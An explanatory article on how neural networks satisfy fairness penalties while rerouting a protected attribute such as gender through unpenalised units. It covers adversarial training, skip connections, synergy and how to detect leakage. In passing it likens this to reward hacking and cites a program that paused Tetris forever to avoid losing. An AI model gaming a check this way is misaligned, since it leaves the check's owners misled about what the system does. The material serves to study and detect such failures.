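# How neural networks satisfy a penalty while keeping the penalised information in other units

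## How a penalty is placed on a network's representation

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the probability that the person in it is smiling. It is made of layers of units, and each unit computes one number from the numbers it receives from earlier layers. Training adjusts the weights in these computations to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. Developers sometimes add a penalty to the loss to keep some piece of information, called the protected attribute, out of the computation. This might be a person's gender or race, or the tag that a particular hospital leaves on its X-rays. The penalty is calculated from the values of certain units. Training can lower it by removing the attribute from the network, but it can also lower it while the network still carries the attribute through units that the calculation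 leaves out, which is called rerouting.

Suppose a classifier must label faces as smiling or not smiling without depending on gender. Researchers often use CelebA for this task, a collection of celebrity photographs that each have 40 yes-or-no labels, including "Smiling" and "Male". According to *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), a fair smile classifier should perform consistently whatever the gender or gender expression of the person pictured. The "Male" label is related to these concepts but doesn't match them exactly, so any penalty that developers compute from it is also inexact.

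In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) write such a classifier as $f(x) = c(h(x))$. The encoder $h$ maps the input $x$ to a list of numbers, the representation, and the output head $c$ computes the prediction from it. In an image network, the head can be as small as one weighted sum of the last layer's units, which a sigmoid function converts to a score between 0 and 1. The values at any layer can count as the representation, so the boundary between encoder and head is a matter of choice.

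The penalised units are the units, directions or layers whose values the penalty measures. The free units are the unmeasured ones that can still influence the output. A set of units is a full cut if every path from input to output passes through it. In the smile classifier, a penalty on the whole last hidden layer covers a full cut because the head receives no other input. A penalty on half of that layer does not cover a full cut, because the head also receives the other half.

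### Shortcuts in the task and in the penalty

Work on this failure borrows from the study of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on systematically different data. One example is a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its prediction. The token is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in the settings where doctors would use the model.

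The definition is less settled than its wide use suggests. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find no unified formal definition in the field. Some researchers identify shortcuts by failure under a change of data, others by a non-causal link to the label, others by fragility under small adversarial changes to the input. Li and his co-authors propose a comparative definition instead. For two features $\alpha$ and $\beta$, let $\Omega_\alpha$ be the pairs of inputs that differ in $\alpha$ and agree in $\beta$, and $\Omega_\beta$ the reverse. Over each set, take the average

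$$S_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta_{f(X_i),f(X_j)} - \delta_{Y(X_i),Y(X_j)}\right],$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if its two subscripts are equal and 0 if not, $f$ is the model's answer and $Y$ the true label. Feature $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to $\beta$ if $S_\alpha < S_\beta$, and the shortcut bias is half the difference. Suppose the true label of a coloured digit depends on the digit alone, and a network answers by colour alone. On pairs that differ only in colour the true labels agree and the answers do not, so $S_{\text{colour}} = -1$. On pairs that differ only in digit class the answers agree and the labels do not, so $S_{\text{digit}} = 1$. The bias is 1, the largest possible value.

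The shortcuts described so far come from the task, but an objective can also offer shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as a shortcut, giving the example of a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Rerouting is also a shortcut in the objective. The developers want the smile classifier to stop carrying gender, but their formula only requires certain measurements of certain units to be low. A network can take both kinds of shortcut at once by using gender to guess who is smiling, since the two correlate in the training photographs, and keeping gender in units where the penalty does not detect it. Something similar happens when developers delete a sensitive field from the input. Geirhos and colleagues recount that removing applicants' names did not stop Amazon's résumé-screening tool from favouring men, since the model could infer gender from, for example,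 the names of all-women colleges.

### An adversary with gradient reversal

One common penalty comes from an adversary, a classifier that developers train alongside the network to predict the protected attribute from its representation. They train the encoder at the same time to make that prediction fail. With $y$ for the task label (smiling), $z$ for the attribute (gender) and $L$ for the loss of each prediction, the whole objective is

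$$\min_{h,c}\;\max_{adv}\;\; L\big(c(h(x)),\,y\big) \;-\; \lambda\, L\big(adv(h(x)),\,z\big).$$

Training updates the adversary's weights to lower the adversary's loss. It updates the encoder's weights to lower the task loss and raise the adversary's loss, and $\lambda$ sets how much the adversary's loss counts relative to the task loss.

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a simple way to run this contest inside ordinary training. Their own attribute was the domain of an image, for instance synthetic or real. Between the encoder and the adversary they insert a gradient reversal layer, which has no weights to learn. In the forward pass, when the network computes its outputs, the layer hands the representation on unchanged. In the backward pass, when training works out how each weight should change, it multiplies the gradient coming back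 from the adversary by $-\lambda$ before the gradient reaches the encoder. An encoder weight $\theta$ therefore follows the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_z}{\partial \theta}\right),$$

with $\mu$ the learning rate, $L_y$ the task loss and $L_z$ the adversary's. Say that for one weight the task gradient is 0.2, the adversary's gradient is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 1. The task alone would lower the weight by $0.2\mu$; with the reversed gradient added, the weight rises by $0.3\mu$. Without the minus sign the encoder would learn to make gender easier to detect. No real function has the identity as its value and a negative multiple of the identity as its derivative, and so *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a later treatment of the method, calls the layer a "pseudo-function".

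*Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) derives the encoder's objective when the adversary and the head are both optimal. The encoder then minimises $-\gamma H(z \mid h) + H(y \mid h)$, where $H$ is conditional entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty, and $\gamma$ plays the part of $\lambda$. This makes the attribute as uncertain as possible given the representation, and the task label as certain as possible. If gender has no bearing on the smile label, the encoder can achieve both. If women smile more often in the training photographs, gender helps to predict the label, so the two terms conflict and $\gamma$ determines the compromise. The conflict also creates an incentive to keep gender information somewhere.

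An adversary receives only the numbers that developers feed to it, so the penalty applies only to information in those numbers. *FairITR* (2026), which concerns rules for assigning medical treatments to patients, attaches its adversary to the last hidden layer rather than the output. It includes a proof that at the global optimum the treatment decisions are independent of the sensitive attribute, whatever the output layer does. The proof relies on the decisions depending only on that hidden layer. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), the encoder produces a feature map with many channels, but the gender adversary receives only each channel's average over the image. The layers that label the pixels also need information about where in the image each feature occurs. The adversary cannot distinguish two maps with the same averages but different spatial patterns,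 so the penalty does not constrain those patterns.

### A penalty on the gap between groups

Another approach leaves the representation alone and constrains the decisions. Demographic parity requires the classifier to give positive answers at the same rate in each group: the share of women it labels as smiling must equal the share of men. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, measure violations by the demographic disparity,

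$$\mathrm{DDP} = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the decision and $s$ the group. Rates of yes-or-no decisions change in jumps and give training no gradient to follow, so the penalty replaces each decision with the score $\sigma(f(x))$ from the sigmoid:

$$\hat{R} = \left(\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,s_i=1}\sigma(f(x_i)) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,s_i=0}\sigma(f(x_i))\right)^{2},$$

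with $n_1$ and $n_0$ the sizes of the two groups. If the average score is 0.54 for women and 0.42 for men, the penalty is $0.12^2 = 0.0144$, times whatever weight the developers give it in the loss.

Even at the output, a penalty on the difference between average scores can be zero while the classifier labels the two groups at different rates. If three women score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 for smiling, and three men score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, both averages are 0.5 and the penalty is zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels two of the women and one of the men as smiling.

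This penalty measures only the network's output, through two group averages, and not any hidden unit. Lohaus and colleagues point out that two quite different internal arrangements could satisfy it. The representation might be independent of gender, though nothing in the formula favours this. Or it might separate men from women clearly, so that the network balances the rates by in effect applying a different standard to each group.

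### A penalty on a direction or a subset of units

Developers can also choose in advance a direction that they think encodes the attribute, and penalise the representation's component along it. The values of a layer's units are the coordinates of a point, and a direction in that space is a weighted combination of units. If the gender direction is the first of two coordinates, the representation $(3, 4)$ has a component of 3 along it and a squared penalty of 9. Training that moves the point to $(0, 4)$ reduces the penalty to zero, because the penalty does not depend on the second coordinate, whatever that coordinate encodes.

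In *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, Bordia and Bowman (2019) apply the idea to word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words. They take pairs such as "man" and "woman", halve the difference between the two embeddings in each pair, stack the results, and extract the few directions $B$ that account for half of the variation among them, which leaves the other half outside $B$. For a matrix $N$ of embeddings that should be neutral, the penalty is $\lambda \lVert NB \rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared components along those directions. In the models they report, the penalty applies only to the input embeddings, and they acknowledge that this does not stop the model from learning bias in its other parameters or in its output embeddings, which remain free.

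In networks with many layers the choice of layer matters as much as the choice of direction. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, work with language models whose representation of a word depends on the sentence around it. For layer $i$ they average the representation of a gendered word $a$, such as "she", over many sentences to get a vector $v_i(a)$, and then penalise

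$$L_i = \sum_{t}\sum_{x}\sum_{a}\big(v_i(a)^{\top}E_i(t,x)\big)^2,$$

where $E_i(t,x)$ is the layer's representation of an occupation word $t$, such as "nurse", in sentence $x$. They can place this on the first layer, the last layer or all layers, and either on the occupation word alone or on every word of the sentence. That makes six penalties from one formula, each with its own set of penalised units.

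Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, penalise something else about a direction, namely the output's response to it. They split an image network at a chosen layer with activations $a(x)$, write $\tilde f$ for the part above, and add

$$L_{RR}(x) = \big(\nabla_{a}\tilde f(a(x))\cdot \mathbf{h}\big)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is now the direction of the unwanted feature. The term is zero when a small step along $\mathbf{h}$ leaves the output unchanged. The layers up to and including the split must stay frozen during this training, because otherwise the feature could come to lie along a different direction from the one in the formula. So the encoder goes on carrying the feature exactly as before, and the penalty bears only on whether the head responds to it along $\mathbf{h}$. Other directions in the same layer remain unmeasured.

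### What a low penalty can leave open

Checking any of these penalties requires a measurement that training did not optimise against. Elazar and Goldberg say that an attribute has leaked if someone can train a classifier to predict it from the representation with better than chance accuracy, and that it is guarded if nobody can. One successful classifier therefore establishes leakage, but one failure does not rule it out. To test for leakage, they freeze the encoder after training, so that it cannot adapt to the test, and then train a new probe, which they call an attacker network, on its representations alone.

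Suppose the smile classifier finishes training with its adversary predicting gender no better than chance. The gender information may be gone, or it may be in units that the adversary did not receive, which is called rerouting. If it was rerouted, the adversary's low score can still be accurate for the penalised units, and a fresh probe on those units would also find no gender information.

Alternatively, the penalised units may still encode gender in a pattern that the adversary lacks the capacity to detect. For example, two units could each take the value 1 or −1 equally often and independently, with equal signs for every man and opposite signs for every woman. The two units together determine gender, but either one alone gives no information about it. An adversary that can only pass a weighted sum of the two through a sigmoid does best by giving every face a probability of one half. The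 proof by Xie and colleagues that the contest removes the attribute assumes unlimited capacity, and *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) warns that adversarial training does not guarantee complete removal, especially when the adversary's capacity is limited.

The adversary may also be capable of detecting the pattern but not have finished learning it, because the encoder changes the representation at every training step. Ganin and Lempitsky note that the adversary's loss indicates how similar the groups' representations are only if the adversary has been trained optimally. Chance accuracy can mean either that the adversary has learned nothing or that its input contains nothing more for it to learn. More capacity or training can help the adversary detect gender information that was in the penalised units all along, but not information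 that has been rerouted to units outside its input.

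## Why a penalty on some units can leave the information in others

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained simple classifiers on the layers of image networks to find out what each layer encodes. They left one question open. If training actively discouraged certain layers from being useful to such a classifier, would this handicap the network, or would the network simply adjust? For a penalty that covers only some of the units, the answer depends on four premises:

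- The attribute helps the network to predict the label.
- Free units can carry the attribute.
- The output depends on those free units.
- The penalty has no gradient on the weights that carry the attribute through them.

If all four premises hold, discarding the attribute raises the task loss, while rerouting it through unpenalised units lowers the penalty and keeps the task loss low. Gradient descent therefore favours rerouting, even if the network has no internal representation of the penalty.

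### A network with two units

The smallest network that shows the effect has two units. The example is an invented illustration with no published study behind it, and anyone can check it by hand. Let $a$ be a feature with mean zero and variance one, and let both units copy it, so that $u = a$ and $v = a$. The output is $w_u u + w_v v$ and the correct answer is $a$ itself, which makes the average squared error $(1 - w_u - w_v)^2$. Developers penalise the output's reliance on $u$ with strength $\lambda$. Ordinary weight decay, a small charge that training commonly puts on every weight, adds $\mu = 0.1$ times each squared weight. The whole loss is

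$$L = (1 - w_u - w_v)^2 + (\lambda + \mu)\,w_u^2 + \mu\, w_v^2.$$

The term $\lambda w_u^2$ is a small version of the gradient penalty that Dreyer and colleagues use, because $w_u$ is the gradient of the output with respect to $u$. Setting both derivatives of $L$ to zero gives

$$(\lambda + \mu)\,w_u = \mu\, w_v = 1 - w_u - w_v,$$

so at the optimum the free weight is $(\lambda+\mu)/\mu$ times the penalised one. With no penalty the two weights are equal at 0.476, and the total reliance on the feature, $w_u + w_v$, is 0.952. With $\lambda = 10$ the ratio is 101 to 1: $w_u$ falls to 0.009 and $w_v$ rises to 0.901. The quantity that the penalty measures, $w_u^2$, has dropped from 0.227 to 0.00008, but total reliance has only dropped from 0.952 to 0.910. A stronger penalty would hardly help. Even as $\lambda$ grows without limit, total reliance stays above 0.909.

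Each premise can be tested by changing the example so that it fails.

| Change to the example | Total reliance, $\lambda = 0$ | Total reliance, $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.952 | 0.910 |
| The correct answer has nothing to do with the feature | 0 | 0 |
| $v$ carries noise instead of the feature, or the output ignores $v$ | 0.909 | 0.090 |
| The penalty covers $v$ as well as $u$ | 0.952 | 0.165 |
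| A single shared weight serves both units | 0.952 | 0.282 |
| Weight decay on $v$ is 5 instead of 0.1 | 0.911 | 0.230 |

When the feature is useless for the task, weight decay removes both weights and there is nothing to reroute. But real networks can encode information that nobody rewarded them for encoding. When Alain and Bengio put probes on a small digit classifier before any training, passing the images through its random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A free unit may therefore encode gender by accident, whether or not gender helps to predict smiling. Often the attribute does help. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) points out that if label and attribute depend on each other, there may be no representation that keeps everything about the label and nothing about the attribute.

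When $v$ cannot carry the feature, the penalty reduces reliance on the feature, as intended, but the squared error rises from 0.008 without the penalty to 0.83 with it. In the original network, the same penalty leaves the error at 0.008, which is why optimisation favours rerouting. How easily free units can carry an attribute also varies. In the last row of the table, $v$ is still available, but using it adds fifty times as much to the loss, and total reliance falls to 0.230.

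Training also doesn't always use every path that the architecture offers. Autoencoders, which compress an input to a code and rebuild the input from it, sometimes use only one part of the code. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately excessive network of 128 layers with a connection that bypassed the first half. Training succeeded and the loss showed no sign of a problem, but their probes found no useful signal in the bypassed half.

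The output may also ignore a free unit that encodes the attribute. In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) describe a unit that correlates strongly with a protected attribute although every weight leading out of it is zero. A probe on that unit would find leakage, but deleting the unit would not change the output. Such cases mattered to them because they wanted to know whether measuring the information on each connection shows which connections to cut. In their experiments, cutting the connections that carried more information about the attribute reduced the output's bias more.

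They also give a reverse case, in which a unit controls whether an attribute reaches the output without encoding that attribute. Suppose a unit adds a yes-or-no attribute $M$ to an independent number $W$ supplied by another unit, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If $W$ is always $-2$, the output is always zero. The unit that supplies $W$ contains no information about $M$, but deleting it sets $W$ to zero, and the output then equals $M$. A penalty on encoded information does not detect this kind of control.

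The premise about gradients fails when the penalty covers both units. It also fails when the units share a weight, because lowering $u$ then lowers $v$ too, even though the penalty doesn't cover $v$. Deep networks fall between the shared and separate cases, since two units in a late layer share the weights of the early layers but have their own weights after that. The penalty's gradient reaches the shared layers but may be weak there. *Unsupervised domain adaptation in brain lesion segmentation with adversarial networks* (2016) warns that, for this reason, an adversary attached only near the top of a network may leave the early layers poorly adapted.

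### When zero information in a layer protects the output

The two-unit network suggests penalising everything on the way to the output. Information theory gives an exact condition for when this is enough. The mutual information between a layer $h$ and an attribute $a$ is

$$I(h;a) = H(a) - H(a \mid h),$$

the amount by which knowing the layer reduces uncertainty about the attribute. For an attribute that splits a population evenly in two, it runs from 0 bits, when the layer says nothing about $a$, to 1 bit, when the layer determines it.

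Information from two sources adds up by the chain rule: count what one source tells about $a$, then what the other tells once the first is known. Applied to a layer $h$ and the output $\hat y$, in either order, the rule gives

$$I(h,\hat y;a) = I(h;a) + I(\hat y;a \mid h) = I(\hat y;a) + I(h;a \mid \hat y).$$

Suppose the output depends on the input through $h$ alone. Anyone who knows $h$ then learns nothing further about $a$ from $\hat y$, so $I(\hat y;a \mid h) = 0$. Mutual information is never negative, and therefore

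$$I(\hat y;a) = I(h;a) - I(h;a \mid \hat y) \le I(h;a).$$

This is the data processing inequality. Zhao and colleagues use it to bound the information a representation can hold about an attribute between zero and the amount in the input. Here it means that if $h$ contains no information about gender, neither does the output, whatever the later layers compute.

The derivation used the words "through $h$ alone", and they amount to requiring that $h$ be a full cut. If some other quantity $s$ also reaches the output, the inequality only gives

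$$I(\hat y;a) \le I(h,s;a) = I(h;a) + I(s;a \mid h).$$

Removing all information from $h$ eliminates the first term but leaves the second. The remaining information can come from a side input. For example, if a medical network receives a scan at its first layer and the patient's postcode just before the output, a penalty on the layers that process the scan does not remove the race information in the postcode.

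Skip connections, which carry values from an earlier layer past the layers in between, create the same problem inside the network. In a residual network, each block adds its result to its input, computing $x + r(x)$. A penalty on $r(x)$ does not apply to the information that $x$ carries around the block. A penalty on the sum covers that information, provided no other connection bypasses the sum.

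The U-Net, a common architecture for marking regions in medical images, has much longer skip connections. Its encoder compresses the image step by step to a narrow layer called the bottleneck, and its decoder expands the result to full size. The skip connections carry the outputs of encoder layers directly to the decoder. *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (2021) contrasts this with a network that has a single stream of layers, where information about the input cannot increase from one layer to the next. In a U-Net it can increase between some layers, because the skip connections deliver information that the preceding layer lacks.

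Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, chose where to place their adversary with this problem in mind. Their protected attribute was the scanner that produced a brain image. To predict a person's age, they used a network without such skips and placed the adversary on a fully connected layer near the end. This was the only layer whose values the age predictor received, so it was a full cut. To segment brain tissue, they used a U-Net, where the bottleneck was the obvious place for the adversary because it holds the most compressed representation. They expected that if they removed scanner information only there, the later layers would "most likely" learn it again and it could still influence the segmentation. They therefore also tried an adversary just before the final prediction, and one that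 received the values from both places. Their expectation about the bottleneck came from reasoning about the design and was not measured, but it agrees with the inequality above.

"Learning again" could mean two things here. If the bottleneck contains no scanner information, later layers can get it only through the skip connections, so the information is rerouted around the penalised layer. If the bottleneck still contains some scanner information that the adversary failed to detect, later layers can recover it from the bottleneck itself, without rerouting. *Unsupervised domain adaptation in brain lesion segmentation with adversarial networks* describes the second case, in which the network could recover the unwanted patterns at greater depth if developers adapt only early layers, and do so imperfectly.

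There is some direct evidence that long skips carry this sort of information. Wilm, Ammeling and Öttl (2024), in *Rethinking U-net Skip Connections for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, measured how strongly each layer's values differed between image sources, such as scanners. As they removed skip connections one after another, the deeper layers became less sensitive to the source. The networks had no adversary, so the result shows that the skips carried source information, but not that a penalty reroutes information through them. A U-Net with every skip removed segmented worse than the original, and the best version lacked only the uppermost skip.

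Even a full cut doesn't guarantee in practice that the information stays out of the output, because the inequality limits the information in the output only as far as training reduces it in the cut. Shimovolos, Shushko and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation to CT Reconstruction Kernels by Enforcing Cross-domain Feature Maps Consistency*, trained U-Nets to mark COVID-19 damage in lung scans. The unwanted information was the reconstruction kernel, a setting that makes an image smoother or sharper. They measured how well the network's outputs overlapped for pairs of images made from the same scan with different kernels, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

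Shimovolos and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.46 without any penalty. An adversary on decoder layers raised it to 0.52, and one on encoder layers raised it to 0.78. Penalising differences between the paired values directly gave 0.58 for the decoder, 0.80 for the encoder and 0.63 for the final predictions. Every path through the network leads to the final predictions, yet penalising them worked less well than penalising the encoder. They attribute this to the early layers containing more information about the kernel. They did not test which units carried the kernel afterwards, so the poor decoder scores are not evidence of rerouting. The scores do show that the wiring diagram alone is not enough to find the best place for a penalty.

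### When every unit passes the test separately

Developers might respond to all this by giving each part of a full cut its own adversary. Even if every adversary is as strong as possible and predicts no better than chance, the parts together can still determine the attribute. For two parts $u$ and $v$ the chain rule reads

$$I(u,v;a) = I(u;a) + I(v;a \mid u).$$

Separate adversaries test $I(u;a)$ and $I(v;a)$. Neither of them tests $I(v;a \mid u)$, what $v$ reveals to someone who already knows $u$.

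Let $a$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $r$ be the result of a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with $a$. One unit holds $u = a \text{ XOR } r$, which is 1 if $a$ and $r$ differ and 0 if they agree. The other unit holds $v = r$. Four cases are equally likely:

| $a$ | $r$ | $u = a$ XOR $r$ | $v = r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

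Whether $u$ is 0 or 1, $a$ is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, so $I(u;a) = 0$. The coin $v$ alone gives no information about $a$ either. But checking whether $u$ and $v$ differ gives $a$ exactly. By the chain rule, the total information is $I(u;a) + I(v;a \mid u) = 0 + 1 = 1$ bit. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls this the canonical example of synergy, information that a whole has but none of its parts has separately.

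The smile classifier used the same code, in which two units have equal or opposite signs, but there one weak adversary received both units. Here each adversary receives only half of the code, so it fails even with unlimited capacity. Its best prediction is a probability of one half for every face, so it sends no gradient back to the encoder. The output can depend completely on the attribute even though every unit is measured accurately.

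More elaborate tests of single units fail too. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019) look for a definition of when a connection carries information about a given variable, and give counterexamples to the simple candidates. Testing each connection alone fails on the XOR code. Testing each connection together with one other fails if the code uses two coins, with $a \text{ XOR } r_1 \text{ XOR } r_2$ on one connection and $r_1$ and $r_2$ on two others, because recovering $a$ then requires all three. Testing what each connection adds to all the others fails if the network keeps a second copy of everything. With two copies of $a \text{ XOR } r$ and two of $r$, no connection adds anything to the other three, although the four together determine $a$.

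Their final definition therefore counts a connection as carrying information about $a$ if its value gives further information about $a$ once the values of some set of other connections in the same layer, possibly an empty set, are known. Oddly, the connection with the coin also counts, though the coin was not computed from $a$. This is unavoidable because $a \text{ XOR } r$ and $r$ are statistically interchangeable. Each is a fair coin independent of $a$, and together they reveal $a$, so measuring their values alone cannot identify one of them as the location of the attribute.

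With this definition, Venkatesh and colleagues prove a version of the full-cut condition for networks of any shape. If no connection that crosses a cut carries information about $a$, every unit beyond the cut is independent of $a$. The first units beyond the cut receive only values from across it, which contain no information about $a$ even jointly, so by the data processing inequality their outputs contain none either. The next units receive values only from these units or from across the cut, so the same argument applies to them, and so on to the output. The connections in the cut may belong to different layers. In a U-Net, for example, a cut can consist of the bottleneck and every skip connection that passes it.

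Checking every subset is impractical, since a layer with 100 units has $2^{99}$ subsets to combine with each unit. It is also unnecessary. Venkatesh and colleagues use the chain rule to show that no connection in a layer carries information about $a$ exactly when the whole layer, taken jointly, is independent of $a$. One strong adversary that receives all the values together can therefore test for this joint independence, which a hundred separate adversaries cannot do. Dinsdale and colleagues did something close to this in their segmentation network by merging the adversary's two branches into a single scanner prediction.

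The counterexamples prove that separate tests can fail, and Venkatesh and colleagues note that engineers deliberately use such codes in cryptography and communication networks, but neither point shows that gradient descent tends to produce them. A trained network normally has no random source for $r$, so it would have to take $r$ from the input, for instance from whether a photograph's background is light or dark. It would then have to learn both to mix $r$ with gender and to undo the mixing later. Copying gender to a free unit, as in the two-unit network, is much simpler.

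### Information that moved, stayed or is new

Finding the attribute in the free units of a penalised network does not show that the penalty put it there. The penalty may have moved the attribute out of the penalised units, or led the network to build a representation of the attribute that it would not otherwise have had. But the attribute may also have been in the free units from the start, where the penalty did not apply.

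A network can make information about an attribute easier to use, but the data processing inequality prevents it from creating information that its inputs lack. Alain and Bengio tested linear probes on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. No layer can contain more information about the category than the layers before it supply, yet the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, because the later layers put the information into a form that a linear classifier could use. In the same way, a smile classifier that loses one representation of gender may build another from hairstyle, jewellery and make-up, much as Amazon's résumé-screening tool used substitutes for applicants' names.

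To tell the three apart, researchers need to train a second network with the same architecture and data but no penalty, then train new probes of the same kind on the same units in both networks. The accuracies below are invented, for an attribute that can be guessed correctly half the time.

| What happened | No penalty: penalised units | No penalty: free units | With penalty: penalised units | With penalty: free units |
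|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attribute stayed in the free units | 90% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| It moved to the free units | 90% | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| The network built it anew | 60% | 60% | 50% | 90% |

In the comparison network, which has no penalty on these units, "penalised units" means the units in the same positions. The penalised network has the same accuracies in the last two rows, so telling them apart requires the comparison network. If probes on the penalised units of the penalised network also score well above one half, the attribute was never removed from those units and the adversary missed it. Two networks can differ by chance, so a convincing comparison needs several training runs of each.

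Probes can also miss a shift in which unit the output relies on. In the two-unit network, both units copy the feature exactly at every value of $\lambda$, so a probe would recover it from either one with or without the penalty. The penalty makes the output rely less on $u$ and more on $v$. Detecting this shift requires changing or deleting the units and observing the effect on the output.

A small change makes the encoding move as well. The weights now come before the units, so $u$ is $w_u a$ plus a little noise, $v$ is $w_v a$ plus independent noise, and the output is $u + v$. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the average squared value of $u$. Noise of fixed variance adds only a constant to the loss, so the best weights are the same as before. If the feature is normally distributed and the noise has variance 0.25, a unit with weight $w$ holds $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + w^2/0.25)$ bits about the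 feature.

| Bits about the feature | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised unit $u$ | 0.47 | 0.0002 |
| Free unit $v$ | 0.47 | 1.04 |
| Both units together | 0.75 | 1.04 |
| Output | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The penalty has removed almost all the information about the feature from the penalised unit $u$, but the layer as a whole now holds more of it than before. The free unit encodes the feature more precisely than the two units together did without the penalty, so it holds new information as well as what moved from $u$.

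Dinsdale and colleagues trained a network to predict age, with and without an adversarial penalty on scanner information in one layer. From that layer, a classifier could identify which of three scanners was used in 96% of cases after ordinary training and 34% after adversarial training, where guessing gives 33%. For the penalised network, they continued training the original adversary instead of starting a fresh probe, which makes the test somewhat weaker. The age predictor received only this layer, so there were no unpenalised units to compare. A U-Net with an adversary only on its bottleneck could produce the same two percentages while its skip connections carried the scanner information to the output.

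## Representations divided into a controlled part and a free part

A skip connection is free of the penalty because developers placed the penalty elsewhere. In other models, developers leave some units free on purpose. They divide a representation into two parts, restrict what one part can usefully hold, and leave the other part to hold the rest.

### One code for the viewpoint and one for the car

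Szabó, Hu and colleagues trained a network to describe a picture of a car in two lists of numbers in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017). The list $N_v$ should hold the viewpoint, and $N_c$ should hold everything else about the car, its "type". A decoder, Dec, rebuilds the picture from both lists. If the division works, Dec can take $N_v$ from one picture and $N_c$ from another and draw the second car from the first viewpoint.

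The training pictures have no labels for viewpoint or type. The network learns from pairs $x_1$ and $x_2$ that show the same car from different viewpoints, and the decoder must rebuild each picture from its own viewpoint code and the other picture's car code:

$$L_{AE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|x_1 - \mathrm{Dec}(N_v(x_1), N_c(x_2))\big|^2 + \big|x_2 - \mathrm{Dec}(N_v(x_2), N_c(x_1))\big|^2\Big].$$

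The viewpoint of $x_2$ does not help reconstruct $x_1$, so $N_c(x_2)$ can contribute only what the two images have in common. $N_v(x_1)$ is computed from $x_1$, and the loss does not limit what it contains. $N_c$ is therefore the controlled part and $N_v$ is the free part.

Suppose the pictures show a van and a coupé, each from the left or the right. One network stores "left" or "right" in $N_v$ and "van" or "coupé" in $N_c$. Another stores both facts in $N_v$, and its decoder ignores $N_c$. Both networks reconstruct every picture perfectly, so both have zero loss. But if a user combines $N_v$ from a picture of the coupé seen from the left with $N_c$ from a picture of the van, the first network draws the van from the left, while the second returns the original picture of the coupé. Szabó and colleagues call this the shortcut problem.

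In the two-unit network, the penalty raised the loss for relying on $u$, and training shifted the reliance to $v$. The swap loss has no such effect when both arrangements rebuild the pictures equally well. In practice it may slightly favour the free part, because a picture always shows the details that the decoder has to redraw, while its partner may hide some of them. Otherwise the outcome depends on factors such as how much room $N_v$ has.

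Szabó and colleagues varied the size of $N_v$ using ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional models. They rendered about 3,000 cars for training and 300 for testing, each from 24 viewpoints in a full circle against a white background. $N_c$ had 1,024 numbers throughout, while $N_v$ had 2, 16 or 128. With the swap loss alone, transfers from one picture to another got worse as $N_v$ grew. Two numbers were enough to group the pictures by viewpoint, but with 128 the groups were no longer well separated. Szabó and colleagues attribute this to the network tending to store everything in $N_v$. Their evidence is indirect, because they tested how well $N_v$ predicts the viewpoint but not how well it predicts the car.

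A small $N_v$ cannot hold a complete description of every picture, so one of the four premises for rerouting fails and the shortcut is prevented. But finding the right size takes trial and error. Szabó and colleagues prefer to add a second loss from a discriminator, a network that receives two pictures and classifies them as a real or fake pair. In a real pair, both pictures show the same car. In a fake pair, the second picture is $\mathrm{Dec}(N_v(x_3), N_c(x_1))$, which combines the viewpoint of an unrelated picture $x_3$ with the car of $x_1$. If the decoder ignores $N_c$, it returns $x_3$, which usually shows a different car, and the discriminator can detect the mismatch. The decoder has to take the car from $N_c(x_1)$ for the pair to pass as real. With this loss, the transfers were as good with 128 numbers in $N_v$ as with 2.

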